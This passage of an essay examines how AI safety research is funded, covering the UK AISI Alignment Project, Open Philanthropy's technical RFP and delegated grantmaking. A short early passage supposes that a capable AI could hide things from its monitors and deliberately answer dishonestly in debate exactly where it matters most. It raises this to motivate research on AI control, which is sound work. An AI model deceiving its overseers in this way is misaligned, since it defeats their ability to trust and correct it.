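Funders can also keep asking for visible output but choose the subject themselves, as FLI did in 2018. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on a larger scale with the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was a large sum for the field; Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

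In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute listed 11 research areas and said it had deliberately chosen ones it thought the AI safety community underrated. They run roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity
- economics and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- guarantees for reinforcement learning
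- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmarks
- methods for training finished models and drawing out their abilities
- AI control, or preventing harm by an AI that may be trying to cause it

Under the first heading, researchers would try to prove what an AI can and cannot hide from the people monitoring it. Complexity theory could help with debate, the method Bob studied. UK AISI points out that in some versions of debate, honest arguments can be intractably harder to make than deceptive ones.

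Even a proof that debate produces honest answers in, say, 99.9% of cases might not be enough. It would be reassuring if the failures were random, but a very capable AI might be able to choose when to fail and answer dishonestly in the cases that matter most. AISI wants to fund theory that deals with this possibility.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares the concepts the institute hopes for to entropy, which made information theory much easier to work on. The institute suspects that formally defining some intuitive ideas about AI security could suddenly make intractable problems approachable. It is paying people to develop these definitions, which could widen the area that researchers can usefully search.

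More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average grant was about £450,000. FLI's first grants had averaged about $190,000.

AISI described three of the winning projects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including to what those systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua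 Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

At least one winner is therefore the kind of physicist Wentworth wants to recruit. The fund also shows that economists and mathematicians will apply when a funder asks questions in terms they know. But it covers experimental subjects too, so only part of the £27 million went to theory.

Applicants still faced demands for output. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told them to list their five most relevant research outputs and say what they would deliver and when. One selection criterion was "clear, tangible outputs." AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after a report on agreed milestones. These terms were at least as strict as FLI's, and applicants also needed the backing of an organization that could wait for the money.

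A theorist can meet such terms when the subject already has agreed definitions, because a proof is a tangible output. A theorist still looking for the right definition would find it harder to promise a result by a particular month. AISI's expert staff worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans for four weeks, which may have helped some of these theorists explain their work but may also have steered them toward promises that were easier to keep.

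The projects began too recently for anyone to know whether they will help, and support for the next group is uncertain. UK AISI first said it would accept new applications in the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* later said a similar program was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need years to learn a subject can't rely on a fund that might run only once.

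FLI could have reserved money for theory in 2015, though it would have had fewer good questions to offer. For example, debate was not proposed as an AI safety method until 2018, so nobody could have asked complexity theorists under what conditions it works.

### The charge against the largest funder today

Critics now make much the same complaint about Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One commenter argues that it is relying on AI to help solve alignment and meanwhile funds methods that won't work on AI much more capable than people. The commenter says the funder likes this work because academics can do it without understanding the deeper problem and because its results are fairly easy to assess.

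The commenter thinks the plan is missing a step. Even if a company has a reasonably well-behaved AI about as capable as a human researcher, it can't just ask the AI to solve alignment, because somebody has to know exactly what to ask and how to recognize a safe answer. Working that out requires theory. The commenter believes that promising people who would prefer to work on that theory are taking jobs on problems they think won't matter, and mentions meeting two who had more or less burned out as a result.

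On this view, the gap could make Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants harmful overall. Coefficient Giving is so large that other donors assume somebody is already taking care of technical research. And if the methods it funds make AI more useful without making it safe, they bring dangerous systems closer.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical research is better evidence about a funding portfolio than the experience of two burned-out acquaintances. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It marked its favorite areas and warned that a few others would face a high bar. Four of the 21 areas involve a good deal of theory or conceptual work.

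| Area | What it covers | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Rare misbehavior | Estimating the chance of behavior too rare to find by testing | Favorite |
| Inductive biases | Explaining which behaviors training tends to produce, including deception | Normal |
| Conceptual clarity | Arguments about risks and research plans, and the nature of agency | High bar |
| New moonshots | Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar |

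Open Philanthropy was willing to consider theory, but it was most interested in theory that people can check against a real model. It preferred to answer questions about current models by experiment wherever possible. Researchers who wanted to study agency needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects, and Open Philanthropy hoped they would connect their work to experiments.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a guide for applicants, comes closest to answering the critics directly. It says conceptual research has had an appeal "out of proportion to its tractability," and adds that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals." It advises anyone considering more than one area to choose one other than conceptual research.

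These repeat, ten years later, two of the defenses of the 2015 funders: the hard problems are not tractable enough, and the funder can't judge the work. The second partly concedes the critics' point, since a funder who can't judge a proposal has a reason to choose one it can judge. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the whole list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew.

Open Philanthropy also conceded that it expected many current safety methods to fail once AI became capable enough. It thought that trusting such systems would take fundamental research toward "a more principled theory" of how they behave. This is close to the first half of claim (c), that the neglected problems matter more. Open Philanthropy disagrees with the critics mainly about whether anyone has a good way to start on those problems.

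The call also offered planning grants of three to six months, which someone with an unusual approach to aligning superintelligence could use to write about it, discuss it with advisors and look for collaborators. A planning grant would have helped Alice at the beginning, but for a full grant she would have needed to make a strong case that the central problems were tractable.

A funder can acquire expertise it lacks. AISI has its own alignment theory team and brought in outside experts to review full proposals. It also concentrated on mathematical subjects, where experts can at least check the proofs. Its first round succeeded in attracting applicants, but that doesn't show AISI could have picked out the best work on the nature of agency.

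### Leaving the choice to someone else

A funder who can't judge a subject can give money to someone who can and let that person choose what to fund. The funder then has to assess one person's judgment instead of dozens of research plans. *ACX Grants Results*, for example, describes grants from a program in which several donors let a blogger hand out their money. One $60,000 grant funded research into how seven natural antibiotics work. Open Philanthropy has supported the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers make small grants, many to independent researchers.

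The obvious risk is that evaluators favor people they know, which can happen even if they are perfectly fair. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people apply and 25 of them have excellent projects. An evaluator knows 20 of the applicants well, including five with excellent projects, and recognizes four of those five projects as excellent. The evaluator recognizes only four of the 20 excellent projects from strangers. If those eight projects are funded, half of the grants go to the evaluator's acquaintances, who are a fifth of the applicants, and 17 excellent projects get nothing.

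With five evaluators who each know a different 20 applicants equally well, at least 20 of the 25 excellent projects would get funding. If all five belong to the same social circle, the extra evaluators add much less. So a funder who delegates should pick evaluators whose social circles don't overlap, which is hard in a small field.

People also disagree about how much evaluators' judgment adds. One researcher argued that giving out a lot of money without good judgment would fill the field with useless projects, and that the people running them would later decide who gets funded. Another, who had talked to funders, answered that most AI safety grants already depended on superficial signs of quality, and thought that spreading the money more evenly might work almost as well.

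Qualified evaluators are also scarce. In March 2026, a grantmaker leaving Coefficient Giving quickly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. At Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker had regularly seen proposals that seemed worth funding get turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

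Much of a grantmaker's work is now finding people and suggesting projects to them. Grantmakers also ask applicants to be more ambitious, change their budgets, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. A grantmaker who works this closely with a researcher could recognize that someone like Alice had spent a useful year without producing anything.

A grantmaker usually can't approve a grant alone. Someone leaving Coefficient Giving described a big part of the job as explaining good projects to senior people who lack the time or background to investigate them. So research that is hard to explain still has to be explained within the funder's organization, and the researcher depends on finding a grantmaker who can do that.

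This system has sometimes worked without any record of output. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the students who were starting MATS as a side project. The first program had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. But the grant was for training, and a funder can count graduates within a few years, whereas the value of a theory might stay in doubt for decades.

In 2015, a funder could have delegated the choice of research, for example by giving MIRI a grant for general support. MIRI's leaders knew the hard problems well and could have decided which researchers to support. But they would probably have chosen agent foundations, while Dario Amodei, who helped judge FLI's competition, would probably have chosen problems closer to existing machine learning. A funder who couldn't tell which of them was right about the research would have had the same trouble deciding whom to trust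 with the money.
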